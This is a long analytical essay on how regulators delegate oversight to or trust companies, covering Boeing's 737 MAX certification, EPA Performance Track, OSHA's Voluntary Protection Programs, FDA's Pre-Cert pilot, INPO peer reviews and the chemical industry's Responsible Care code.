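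The FAA already had evidence that Boeing's representatives were not independent. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases. In some of them, the FAA had found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented Boeing instead. The FAA still went on to delegate most of the certification work on the MAX, so its trust depended little on what it had learned about these employees.

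Some FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection (p. 57). In an FAA staff survey, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation replied to the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but the results fit the other evidence.

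View from the Wing argues that there is little reason to think the FAA would have rejected Boeing's assumptions if it had done the work itself. The House committee thinks that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. The committee makes a stronger case that specialists would have noticed the problem than that the agency would have acted on it. FAA test pilots knew of the 2016 redesign but did not tell other FAA offices, and a specialist who objected might have been overruled.

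Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often harsh. But it draws heavily on Boeing's emails, and a panel of aviation authorities from several countries also found that the FAA had delegated too much and did not know enough about MCAS. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If so, the rules allowed a manufacturer to put a dangerous design into service without telling the regulator what it knew.

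### Taking the authority back

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. In November 2019 it announced that only its own staff would issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In February 2022 it did the same for the 787, which had problems such as unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels (Michigan Public, 2022). The agency said it would keep this authority until Boeing's factories could "consistently produce 787s that meet FAA design standards" (Shepardson and Johnson, 2022).

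In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law required the FAA to curb manufacturers' interference with employees who act on the agency's behalf, and to set up an expert panel to examine this system. In a letter, the Senate Commerce Committee described one of the law's goals as returning critical safety decisions to the FAA.

In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to restore Boeing's right to certify its own aircraft. The official who drafted the request described "a steady improvement" in quality. But *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the official's own data showed the opposite. The average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or nearly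 three in total. The FAA had data from only three inspections of the 787.

The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority, but could not produce them. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating complaints of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. They seem to have relied on a general impression that Boeing was improving, as outsiders do when they judge a reputation. The FAA could have checked that impression against the more than 900 inspections it had paid for.

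On 5 January 2024, while the request was still awaiting approval from senior officials, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets, and a photograph showed it closed again with bolts missing in three places. Boeing's finance chief later admitted that the company had for years "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right".

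Boeing had delivered that aircraft in October 2023, while FAA staff were issuing every MAX certificate, so an independent inspector at the end of production had approved an aircraft with a dangerous defect. The inspector general also found weaknesses earlier in the process. FAA inspectors had completed more than 300 audits in three years, far more than required, but they relied on their own experience to choose much of what they examined. They also rarely came outside the weekday first shift, although some assembly work happened only at other times. Boeing itself had reported about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases in which it had broken production rules.

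The expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024. It made 15 findings and 31 recommendations about Boeing's safety culture, its safety management system and the FAA's ability to oversee that system. Boeing had promised in the 2015 settlement to build the safety management system, which was meant to find hazards before they caused accidents. Employees told the panel they believed the new system should run alongside the existing safety systems without disturbing them. The inspector general found that the new system did not receive data on faults recorded by Boeing's manufacturing quality system, so it lacked some of the information it most needed.

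After the blowout, the FAA limited 737 production and ordered Boeing to write a recovery plan, which the company delivered in May 2024. According to a statement on the Department of Transportation website, there also had to be "a shift in the company's safety culture".

### Certificates in alternating weeks

The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it regained its authority. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. On 26 September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing would start issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on 29 September, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

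The FAA was slow to return the rest of Boeing's authority. At a conference in Singapore in early 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the company was making progress but still "needs to do more", Airways reported. On 17 July the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On 20 July Boeing regained the authority to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

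This was a much better way to decide than the 2023 attempt. Boeing's representatives and the FAA did the same job on the same types of aircraft over the same months. If the representatives had been approving aircraft without checking them properly, they would probably have recorded fewer problems than the FAA did. The agency was testing how the representatives worked, and Boeing's reputation had no bearing on the result.

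Outsiders will find it hard to judge how strong the evidence was. In its July announcement, the FAA published no defect counts, did not define "comparable", and did not explain how it had assigned aircraft to weeks. The assignment could matter because before 2019 Boeing could choose when to present an aircraft for inspection, which sometimes left its representatives too little time. If Boeing had any control over the timing, it could have kept its most troublesome aircraft for its own weeks or for the FAA's, and either choice would have distorted the comparison.

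Boeing's representatives also knew that the FAA was comparing their findings with its own and that the company's authority depended on the result, and people tend to be careful in those conditions. Eight good months show that the representatives can inspect as thoroughly as the FAA. They are weaker evidence that the representatives will keep doing so when deliveries are late and the FAA no longer inspects in the other weeks. The FAA could check by taking back inspections for a few weeks a year without warning.

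The comparison was also much better at detecting common faults than rare ones. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 leaves the factory with a defect as serious as the missing bolts, and each side inspected 150 aircraft. The chance that none of the 300 had such a defect is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If none did, careful and careless inspectors would have had identical records on the most serious defects. Similar findings may also mean that both sides missed the same defects. An inspector at the end of the line can easily miss a defect hidden behind a finished cabin wall.

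None of this evidence is about design, because someone issuing an airworthiness certificate checks that an aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design. If Boeing and the FAA had alternated weeks issuing certificates in 2017, they could have agreed about every aircraft and still approved all of them with the same dangerous software. The inoperative sensor alert is a partial exception. The approved design included a working alert, so a thorough check of the finished aircraft might have caught its absence.

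To test delegation of design work in the same way, FAA engineers would have to repeat a random sample of the safety analyses that Boeing's representatives had approved, without seeing the original conclusions. This would be slow and expensive, and would need specialists, whom the FAA has struggled to employ in sufficient numbers. But it would produce evidence on the question that the MAX crashes raised.

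### The safety record that delegation helped to build

Defenders of delegation can fairly say that flying became very safe under it. According to an FAA fact sheet from August 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. Anyone who thinks a company's employees can never be trusted to check its work has to explain this safety record.

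The safety record is less useful for deciding how much to delegate. It reflects the work of pilots, airlines, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as manufacturers' representatives, and it mostly covers older designs that regulators approved before ODA existed. The House committee notes that the FAA grounded two Boeing models developed under ODA, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the MAX in 2019, but it accepts that ODA was not to blame for all of their problems.

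The MAX crashes did not affect the safety record of US airlines, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines. Two months after the second crash, Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told foreign regulators that in 90 million flights "we've had one fatality". He was right, but those flights provided little evidence about the safety of a design that had been in service for less than two years.

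View from the Wing's best argument is that when the FAA's few inspectors repeat a final check that Boeing can do equally well, they have less time to watch assembly, where somebody might notice missing bolts before a wall covers them. The FAA gives the same reason for restoring Boeing's authority, and says its staff will watch critical assembly stages and follow trends in production quality. The unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors made a related argument against delegating design decisions. A month before the FAA certified the MAX, they warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that specialists needed to be involved while a design was being developed. The unions had their members' jobs to protect, but their warning soon proved right about MCAS.

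The FAA still controls other decisions. Boeing cannot approve the designs of its next two MAX models by itself. In November 2026 it was also preparing to open a new 737 assembly line, but it could not deliver aircraft from there until it completed an FAA audit (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

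## Programmes that inspected trusted companies less

Boeing's own employees issued certificates on the government's behalf. Other US regulators have conceded less to trusted companies, keeping the power to inspect them but using it less often. The main argument for this is that inspectors are scarce. *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, by the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, counts about 2,200 inspectors for 8 million American workplaces. Time spent inspecting a careful factory may therefore be better spent at a careless one.

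Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors find a serious hazard on 20% of visits to ordinary sites and 5% of visits to trusted ones. Moving 100 visits from trusted sites to ordinary ones would then uncover 15 more hazards. If the trusted sites are no safer than the others, the move uncovers no more hazards, and the operators of trusted sites learn that they are unlikely to be inspected. The policy's value therefore depends on whether a regulator can tell which sites are safer.

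### Joining Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000. Its head, Carol Browner, said the programme was for "the environmental leaders in the corporate world". Officials hoped that rewarding the best facilities would encourage others to improve and free inspectors to deal with the worst, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*

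To join, a facility needed:

- an environmental management system, meaning a regular procedure for setting environmental goals, acting on them and checking the results, which an independent auditor had to assess from 2004 onwards;
- no criminal conviction for an environmental offence in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three;
- evidence of two past improvements, and four commitments to do more than the law required;
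- a way of informing its neighbours and responding to their concerns.

Each facility set its own targets, and EPA asked only that they be "significant". Staff judged the applications without visiting the facilities and admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants (75%). Members reported progress every year and reapplied every three years. EPA made about 250 site visits during the life of the programme, so most members never had one.

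In return, members received a flag, a chance at special awards and meetings with senior officials. EPA also made members a low priority for routine inspections and let them report some air pollution less often. Members that produced large quantities of hazardous waste could keep it on site two or three times as long as other companies could. EPA officials defended some of these concessions by arguing that companies with a clean record and a management system were better at preventing spills.

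### Leaders or extroverts

Coglianese and Nash wanted to know what distinguished the members. With a colleague, they picked five member facilities at random from those eligible in one region. They matched each with a facility in the same industry that had never applied and had a similar number of employees, legal record and surrounding community. They then interviewed the environmental manager at each of the ten facilities.

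Managers in both groups took the law seriously and described good relations with their neighbours. Toxic releases had fallen at nine of the ten facilities. The members differed in that their bosses cared more about joining voluntary programmes and they liked to talk about their environmental work. One member's manager hoped that joining would help the plant recover from a "tainted past". Managers at facilities that had not joined wanted to obey the rules, avoid accidents and run the business.

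A survey answered by 678 facilities gave similar results. Applicants to Performance Track rated recognition as a top performer much more highly than other facilities did, at an average of 4.19 against 3.58. They also consulted community and environmental groups more often. But applicants and other facilities rated exemption from inspections almost identically, at 3.23 and 3.22, so lighter oversight does not seem to have been what attracted the applicants. Coglianese and Nash called the members "extroverts" and found no evidence that they systematically outperformed similar facilities.

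The matched-pair study is weaker evidence on performance than on motives. It covered only ten facilities, and because the researchers matched them on their legal records, they could not have found much difference in compliance even if members were usually more law-abiding. The survey's response rates were also low, at 33% for applicants and 21% for the random sample.

In 2007 EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, compared a random sample of members with their industries. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average, and 22 of 35 had a better compliance record than average. EPA took this as confirmation that its members led their peers, but a few very dirty plants can raise an average so far that most plants release less than the average. If nine plants each release 100 tonnes and the tenth releases 1,100, the average is 200 tonnes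 and nine of the ten are better than average. The figures suggest that members were decent performers, though more than a third of those checked for compliance had worse records than their industry's average.

EPA's screening had some value. In two of three statistical analyses, the applicants it admitted released about three million fewer pounds of toxic material than those it rejected or that withdrew, though other measures of pollution showed no clear difference. EPA never collected the same information from facilities that had not applied, so it had no basis for calling its members the best in their industries.

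EPA also credited the programme with large gains, including 2.87 billion gallons of water saved. Managers told Coglianese and Nash that joining had been easy because they were already doing most of what the programme required, so many of these savings might have happened anyway. The inspector general found that only two of 30 members had met all their commitments. EPA replied that many of the goals were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of them. When companies choose their own goals, it is hard to tell an ambitious company that fell short from one that did not try.

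In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* quoted Lisa Jackson, soon to be head of the EPA, calling Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She closed the programme in 2009.

### How OSHA chooses its stars

Performance Track was modelled on the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), started in 1982. VPP's entry tests are stricter because OSHA looks at how many workers get hurt at a site and visits the site before admitting it.

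Nearly all members belong to the top level, Star. A Star site must have a safety management system and no recent wilful violations. Its yearly number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers must be below its industry's average, and so must its rate of cases that cause time off, restricted duties or a change of job.

The comparison is generous because a site can set its own three-year average against the highest of its industry's last three yearly rates. In the petroleum industry, for example, the rate was 2.5 in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. A site that averaged 3.6 over those years could qualify by choosing 2000, although its rate was more than 40% above the industry's three-year average.

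OSHA usually sends three to five staff on a visit of about four days, often with help from volunteers from companies already in the programme. The team checks the injury records, walks through the site and interviews workers. Four of OSHA's ten regional offices kept figures on admissions, and they had approved between 83% and 99% of applicants.

OSHA exempts members from routine inspections, but still inspects them after a death, some serious injuries or a formal complaint. Members evaluate themselves every year, and OSHA returns to Star sites every three to five years to decide whether they should stay in the programme.

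### Deaths, injury rates and removals

*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well OSHA supervised the programmes' members. It identified 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one where three workers had died in separate incidents. Another site kept its Star status after OSHA found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious. Of the other 13 sites, five withdrew, OSHA put five on a year's conditional status, and three were still under investigation.

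These deaths do not show that member sites were unusually dangerous. The programme covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008, and a rough calculation from GAO's figures gives about one death a year per 100,000 of them, compared with about five nationally. This comparison probably makes member sites look safer than they were, because the national count includes farming, fishing and other dangerous jobs that are rare in the programme, and GAO warned that its list of member-site deaths might be incomplete. The stronger criticism is that OSHA's programme files contained no record of anyone asking, after a death, whether the site still deserved its status.

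GAO also found that 12% of members had an injury rate above their industry's average in 2007. One had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. OSHA's inspector general later found that 9% had above-average rates. He pointed out that a site could remain in the programme for five or six years with too high a rate, because OSHA might not review it for several years and then gave it two more years to improve.

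OSHA officials answered that members' rates were typically about half their industries' averages. But companies supply these figures themselves. GAO compared sampled sites' reports with what OSHA's reviewers had noted, where it could, and found that the two disagreed in 35% of cases. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Regional offices needed special permission to see the medical records that would let them verify the rates, and in almost 80% of cases they had not obtained it before visiting. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries.

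OSHA wanted to expand the programme, which gave its staff a reason to be lenient. The agency originally expected few sites to qualify for Star. In 2002 its head announced a plan to increase membership tenfold, to 8,000, and the national office later gave each region a yearly target for new members. Membership doubled between 2003 and 2008.

By August 2015, 1,421 sites had left VPP. Coglianese and Nash report that OSHA had terminated only 31 of them and asked another 13 to leave because of high injury rates. Some of the others may have left under pressure, but the records do not show how many.

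### The programme in 2026

VPP is still running, and the Trump administration's Department of Labor has announced an expansion that will let businesses carry out "regular self-evaluations and avoid routine inspections", according to Safety+Health. A House bill, the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025*, would require the secretary of labor to run such a programme.

The current rules, in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), took effect on 16 June and address some of GAO's complaints. Within 30 days of a report that a member's employee has died, OSHA must now mark the site as inactive and ask it to take down its flag. If OSHA finds the death was work-related and cites the company, regional officials must meet its managers and then either begin to remove the site or tell the national office that no further action is needed. A site that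 OSHA expels cannot reapply for three years. But applicants may still choose "the most advantageous single year" when comparing their injury rates with their industry's.

The manual also creates two new honours for members with long records. Sites that have held Star status for at least 15 years in a row, and meet other conditions such as no recent serious citations, can become Elite members and go longer between OSHA's reviews. Sites with at least 25 years can instead become Emeritus. Emeritus sites receive a letter of commendation and have no further reviews, but they leave VPP and return to the list for routine inspections if it covers them.

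A site with Elite status is inspected less often because of its long record, although its managers, machinery and workforce may have changed in 15 years. Emeritus status is safer because it honours the record but leaves the company open to the same inspections as everyone else.

### Appraising the company before the product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to judge a company first and then spend less time reviewing its products. In July 2017 it began a pilot for software that works as a medical device, such as programs that help diagnose a disease. Developers often update such programs, and the FDA thought a system of rules dating from 1976 was poorly suited to them.

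FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes a planned "excellence appraisal", in which staff would examine a developer's culture of quality and its ability to make safe and effective products and monitor them, using measurable indicators wherever possible. A developer that passed would get a shorter review of each new product. FDA would then track how the product performed in use.

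FDA enrolled only nine companies because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people or firms. The agency then ran two kinds of test. In the first, staff checked whether a summary of an appraisal could have replaced some of the usual documents for products they had already reviewed. In the second, companies submitted new products for ordinary review through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Staff compared the result with a mock application made up of an appraisal and a shortened review. Only the ordinary review counted towards FDA's decision.

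In the tests on past products, reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company was certified, as long as nobody expected them to check the basis for it, or a detailed report that they could study for themselves. Summaries in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had no experience of the appraisals. The bare statement saves the most time, but only because the reviewer takes a colleague's opinion of the company on trust. Checking that opinion against the detailed report uses up much of the time saved.

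FDA could not tell from the comparison with ordinary review whether the shortcut was safe. With nine companies and one type of application, it had few products to test, and it decided that De Novo applications were not the best way to test the idea. The companies volunteered a lot of information, but staff struggled to standardise it and to develop a method that would give consistent results.

FDA concluded in September 2022 that its approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It could not make companies supply information that the law did not already require, or limit the new treatment to companies it had appraised. When FDA approves a device through the De Novo route, it sets requirements that apply to later equivalent devices from any manufacturer, so special terms for a trusted company would have been available to its competitors too.

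New legislation could remove these obstacles, and a power to demand the same data from every company would make them easier to compare. FDA would still need to show that companies with good indicators make safer software. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, Al-Faruque (2022) reports that Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents medical technology companies, said the agency should have known from the beginning that it lacked the authority. Al-Faruque also points out that the scheme would have favoured established companies, because even a careful new company has little past performance to show an appraiser.

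### What regulators could see

Officials in all three programmes wanted to reward safety or good environmental performance, but they could more easily observe whether a company had a written system, completed a long form and was willing to meet them. These signs have some value, because a plant with no plan for preventing spills is probably worse than one with a plan. But all ten plants in Coglianese and Nash's matched pairs had some kind of environmental management system, including the five that never applied to Performance Track. Asking companies to rate themselves would not have helped either. In the survey, applicants rated their own environmental performance 4.6 out of 5 on average, and non-applicants rated theirs 4.2.

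Willingness to engage can also be valuable, since a company that discusses its problems with inspectors is easier to supervise than one that hides them. But these programmes rewarded companies for their openness by inspecting them less.

OSHA's injury rates come closest to measuring safety, but they are unreliable for small sites, where a few injuries make a large difference. In an industry that averages 2.4 injuries a year per 100 workers, a site with 40 workers can have at most two injuries in three years if it is to beat the average. A site of that size with an injury rate 50% above average would expect about 4.3 injuries, but would have roughly a one in five chance of passing. Some small sites can also use the best three of their last four years, which makes passing easier. In 2008, 39% of members had 100 workers or fewer.

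Injury rates are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, because a chemical plant can go years with few falls or cut fingers while neglecting the valves that prevent an explosion.

### Finding the worse firms

In *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010) were more favourable to Performance Track than Coglianese and Nash were. They judged that its ideas, design and implementation had "mixed success", and they urged EPA to keep experimenting with voluntary programmes because the country's environmental problems were too large for traditional regulation alone. They recommended more tightly focused programmes, independent evaluation and new ways to validate companies' performance. EPA helped pay for both teams' research, so its funding does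 not explain why their conclusions differed.

Hassell and colleagues thought that voluntary programmes could complement ordinary regulation, and Coglianese and Nash accepted that they might make modest additions to it. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether such programmes were worth more effort. Coglianese and Nash were doubtful partly because so few companies joined. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) report that the programme had 547 members when it closed, and that five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, owned 142 of them. By comparison, around 700,000 American facilities needed environmental permits.

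They also thought that programmes offering large rewards would always have few members. An agency that offers larger rewards has to make entry harder, or it will be embarrassed when an undeserving company receives them. Most companies then decide that joining is not worth the trouble. EPA's SunWise programme offered members almost nothing and had about 13,000 of them, while a programme that offered substantial relief from regulation had attracted eight companies.

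Exempting VPP sites also freed few inspectors for work elsewhere, which undermines the argument that inspecting trusted companies less makes better use of scarce inspectors. The roughly 2,200 sites are about 0.03% of American workplaces and, although larger than most, employed less than 1% of the workforce in 2008. Admitting a single site takes OSHA between 12 and 20 working days of staff time, and OSHA has acknowledged that the programme "has stretched OSHA resources", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*.

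Concentrating on worse firms still makes sense despite these failures, because a regulator can do it without a membership programme for trusted companies. It can inspect sites where workers complain, injuries are frequent or earlier visits found hazards. It can also inspect a small random sample of all sites, members and non-members alike, without warning. That would preserve some deterrent everywhere and give the regulator the comparison that EPA and OSHA both lacked. If inspectors kept finding fewer hazards at member sites than at similar non-member sites, the regulator would have a good reason to visit members less often.

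## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear power and chemicals

In some industries, outsiders blame every company for one company's accident. Chemical industry polls around 1990 showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes this kind of shared reputation as a commons, like a fishing ground that one crew can ruin for everyone by overfishing.

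Sharing a reputation gives companies a reason to police one another. In the earlier example, a company with a reputation worth $20 billion would pay at most $10 million for a precaution that cost $50 million. Suppose 26 such companies would each lose $20 billion if any one of them had the disaster. The precaution is then worth $260 million to them together, so they should insist on it. But the company that has to pay for it still gains only $10 million, so the others need some way to make it pay. Even a perfectly united industry would reject the precaution if it cost more than $260 million, although it is worth $1 billion to society.

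American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers set up programmes to police themselves ten years apart, with very different results.

### Inspectors from other power companies

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years without a major accident affecting the public. By the 3/*n* rule, that record was consistent with an accident rate as high as 0.75% per reactor per year, which would mean about a 40% chance each year of an accident somewhere among the 70 reactors in operation.

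The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody, but utilities cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors. A presidential commission said that obeying government rules did not guarantee safety, and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, partly in the hope of avoiding stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors and can close them. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010).

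INPO relies mainly on peer inspections. Its teams include staff on loan from other utilities, and by 2010 they had visited each plant about every two years. They judge a plant against standards higher than the NRC's legal minimum and examine how well the utility's head office supports it. INPO then briefs the utility's chief executive in person, in front of the managers responsible. It now also monitors operating data between visits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

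James Ellis, then chief executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that "self-regulation cannot be effective without an effective means of enforcement" (in StoneTurn, 2011, a review of nuclear industry safety). In INPO's early years, some utilities ignored its findings. INPO asked a group of senior executives under Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, to assess its work, and on their advice it began giving each plant a numerical rating.

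Chief executives must attend a private meeting where INPO goes through the ratings, and those whose plants rated poorly have to explain themselves to their peers. StoneTurn calls this "management by embarrassment". The practice seems to hold executives' attention. Morris said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

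A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance costs. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power. The rating helps determine a utility's premium, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Like an NIH grant holder, a utility therefore has something to lose from carelessness even if no accident has happened.

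### Peach Bottom, 1987

The political scientist Joseph Rees judged this system a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews. One of the book's main cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC ordered to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO had evaluated every American plant a few times by the mid-1980s, so it had already been to Peach Bottom. But it had no legal power to close a reactor, and its findings had little effect on managers who were prepared to be embarrassed. Its strength was that it could appeal to their superiors. Rees describes in detail how INPO got Peach Bottom's managers replaced. Ellis was probably referring to the same case when he said that one company's board had changed its executives in response to INPO's "escalating concerns".

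Peer pressure thus helped remove the people responsible, but only a government order stopped the reactor. In other cases, INPO succeeded without an order. Several times in its first 15 years, it persuaded utilities to shut a plant or delay starting one until they had dealt with a safety problem. Those utilities knew that INPO could go to the NRC, which Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the agency its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close.

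### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid, which operators add to the water to help control the reactor. The NRC says this acid can corrode the lid's metal. It had eaten a cavity 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, through the carbon steel to the stainless steel liner, according to Nuclear Engineering International. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue to confront the industry since Three Mile Island.

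NRC investigators found that the corrosion had been evident since at least 1998 and that the utility, FirstEnergy, missed several chances to notice it. If INPO kept to its usual timetable, its teams visited the plant about twice in those years. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC, FirstEnergy and the rest of the industry for failing to follow up on experience from other plants.

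The regulator had done no better than the peers. Just before the discovery, the NRC had put Davis-Besse in its top performance category and let the plant postpone a shutdown that was meant to check for cracked tubes. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, said the agency had admitted giving the plant little attention because other plants seemed to need more. In effect, the NRC's misplaced trust in the plant had led it to inspect the plant less.

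In a report on the incident leaked to *The New York Times*, INPO blamed the utility for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other utilities might be doing the same. The argument from shared reputation is weak here because an accident would have hurt every utility, but only the owner of Davis-Besse lost money each day the plant was shut down.

It also complicates the best-known evidence for INPO's success. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in a year, and by 2010 the figure was about 91%. Good maintenance raises output by preventing breakdowns, but putting off an inspection raises it too. Other figures are harder to discount. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at a typical reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Even so, nobody can say how much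 of this was due to INPO, because every American nuclear utility has always been a member, leaving no outsiders for comparison.

### Ratings the public cannot see

INPO does not publish its evaluations. It told GAO that if it did, plant staff would be less candid and utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements. INPO has some experience to support this. It used to send each evaluation to the whole industry, and Ellis said discussions became more open once it sent them only to the utility concerned.

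The objection is that people who live near a reactor cannot find out when the industry considers it badly run. In 1985, Sillin's group recommended that INPO name the best plants and those needing special attention. According to StoneTurn, this was the group's only recommendation that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also called for naming chronic poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance.

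NRC inspectors at each plant have had to read INPO's evaluations since 1990, so the evaluations are not secret from the regulator. But INPO's secrecy has affected what the NRC tells the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided against issuing a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already alerted the utilities privately. That is few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but GAO recommended that the NRC publish notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

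The NRC had also relied on INPO to save work. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. In 1982 it cut these visits to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC continued to make thousands of ordinary inspections, and in 1991 GAO found no sign that INPO's evaluations were replacing them.

Secrecy also makes INPO's success hard for outsiders to check. Rees obtained its documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that must answer freedom-of-information requests because the federal government owns it. He would have had far less evidence if every utility had been private. StoneTurn proposes that utilities publish their own evaluations, which would keep INPO's inspectors out of public disputes.

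### A code for chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

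Responsible Care's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. The codes required members to make an effort but not to achieve particular results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

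King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the yearly reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

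Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and in King and Lenox's main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which looked only at how companies changed over time, found no significant difference. That analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, because the effect of joining can't be measured in companies that were members throughout. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it. The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

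King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. With no inspections or penalties, a poor performer could display the same badge as a good one, and outsiders who might have put pressure on it could not tell the two apart. They call this a "smoke screen". This plausibly explains why members had little reason to hurry, but it explains less well why they were dirtier to begin with. The association had imposed the programme on companies that already belonged to it, and the researchers found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later.

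### What outside certification changed

Two later studies by the same pair of economists, both covering 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point.

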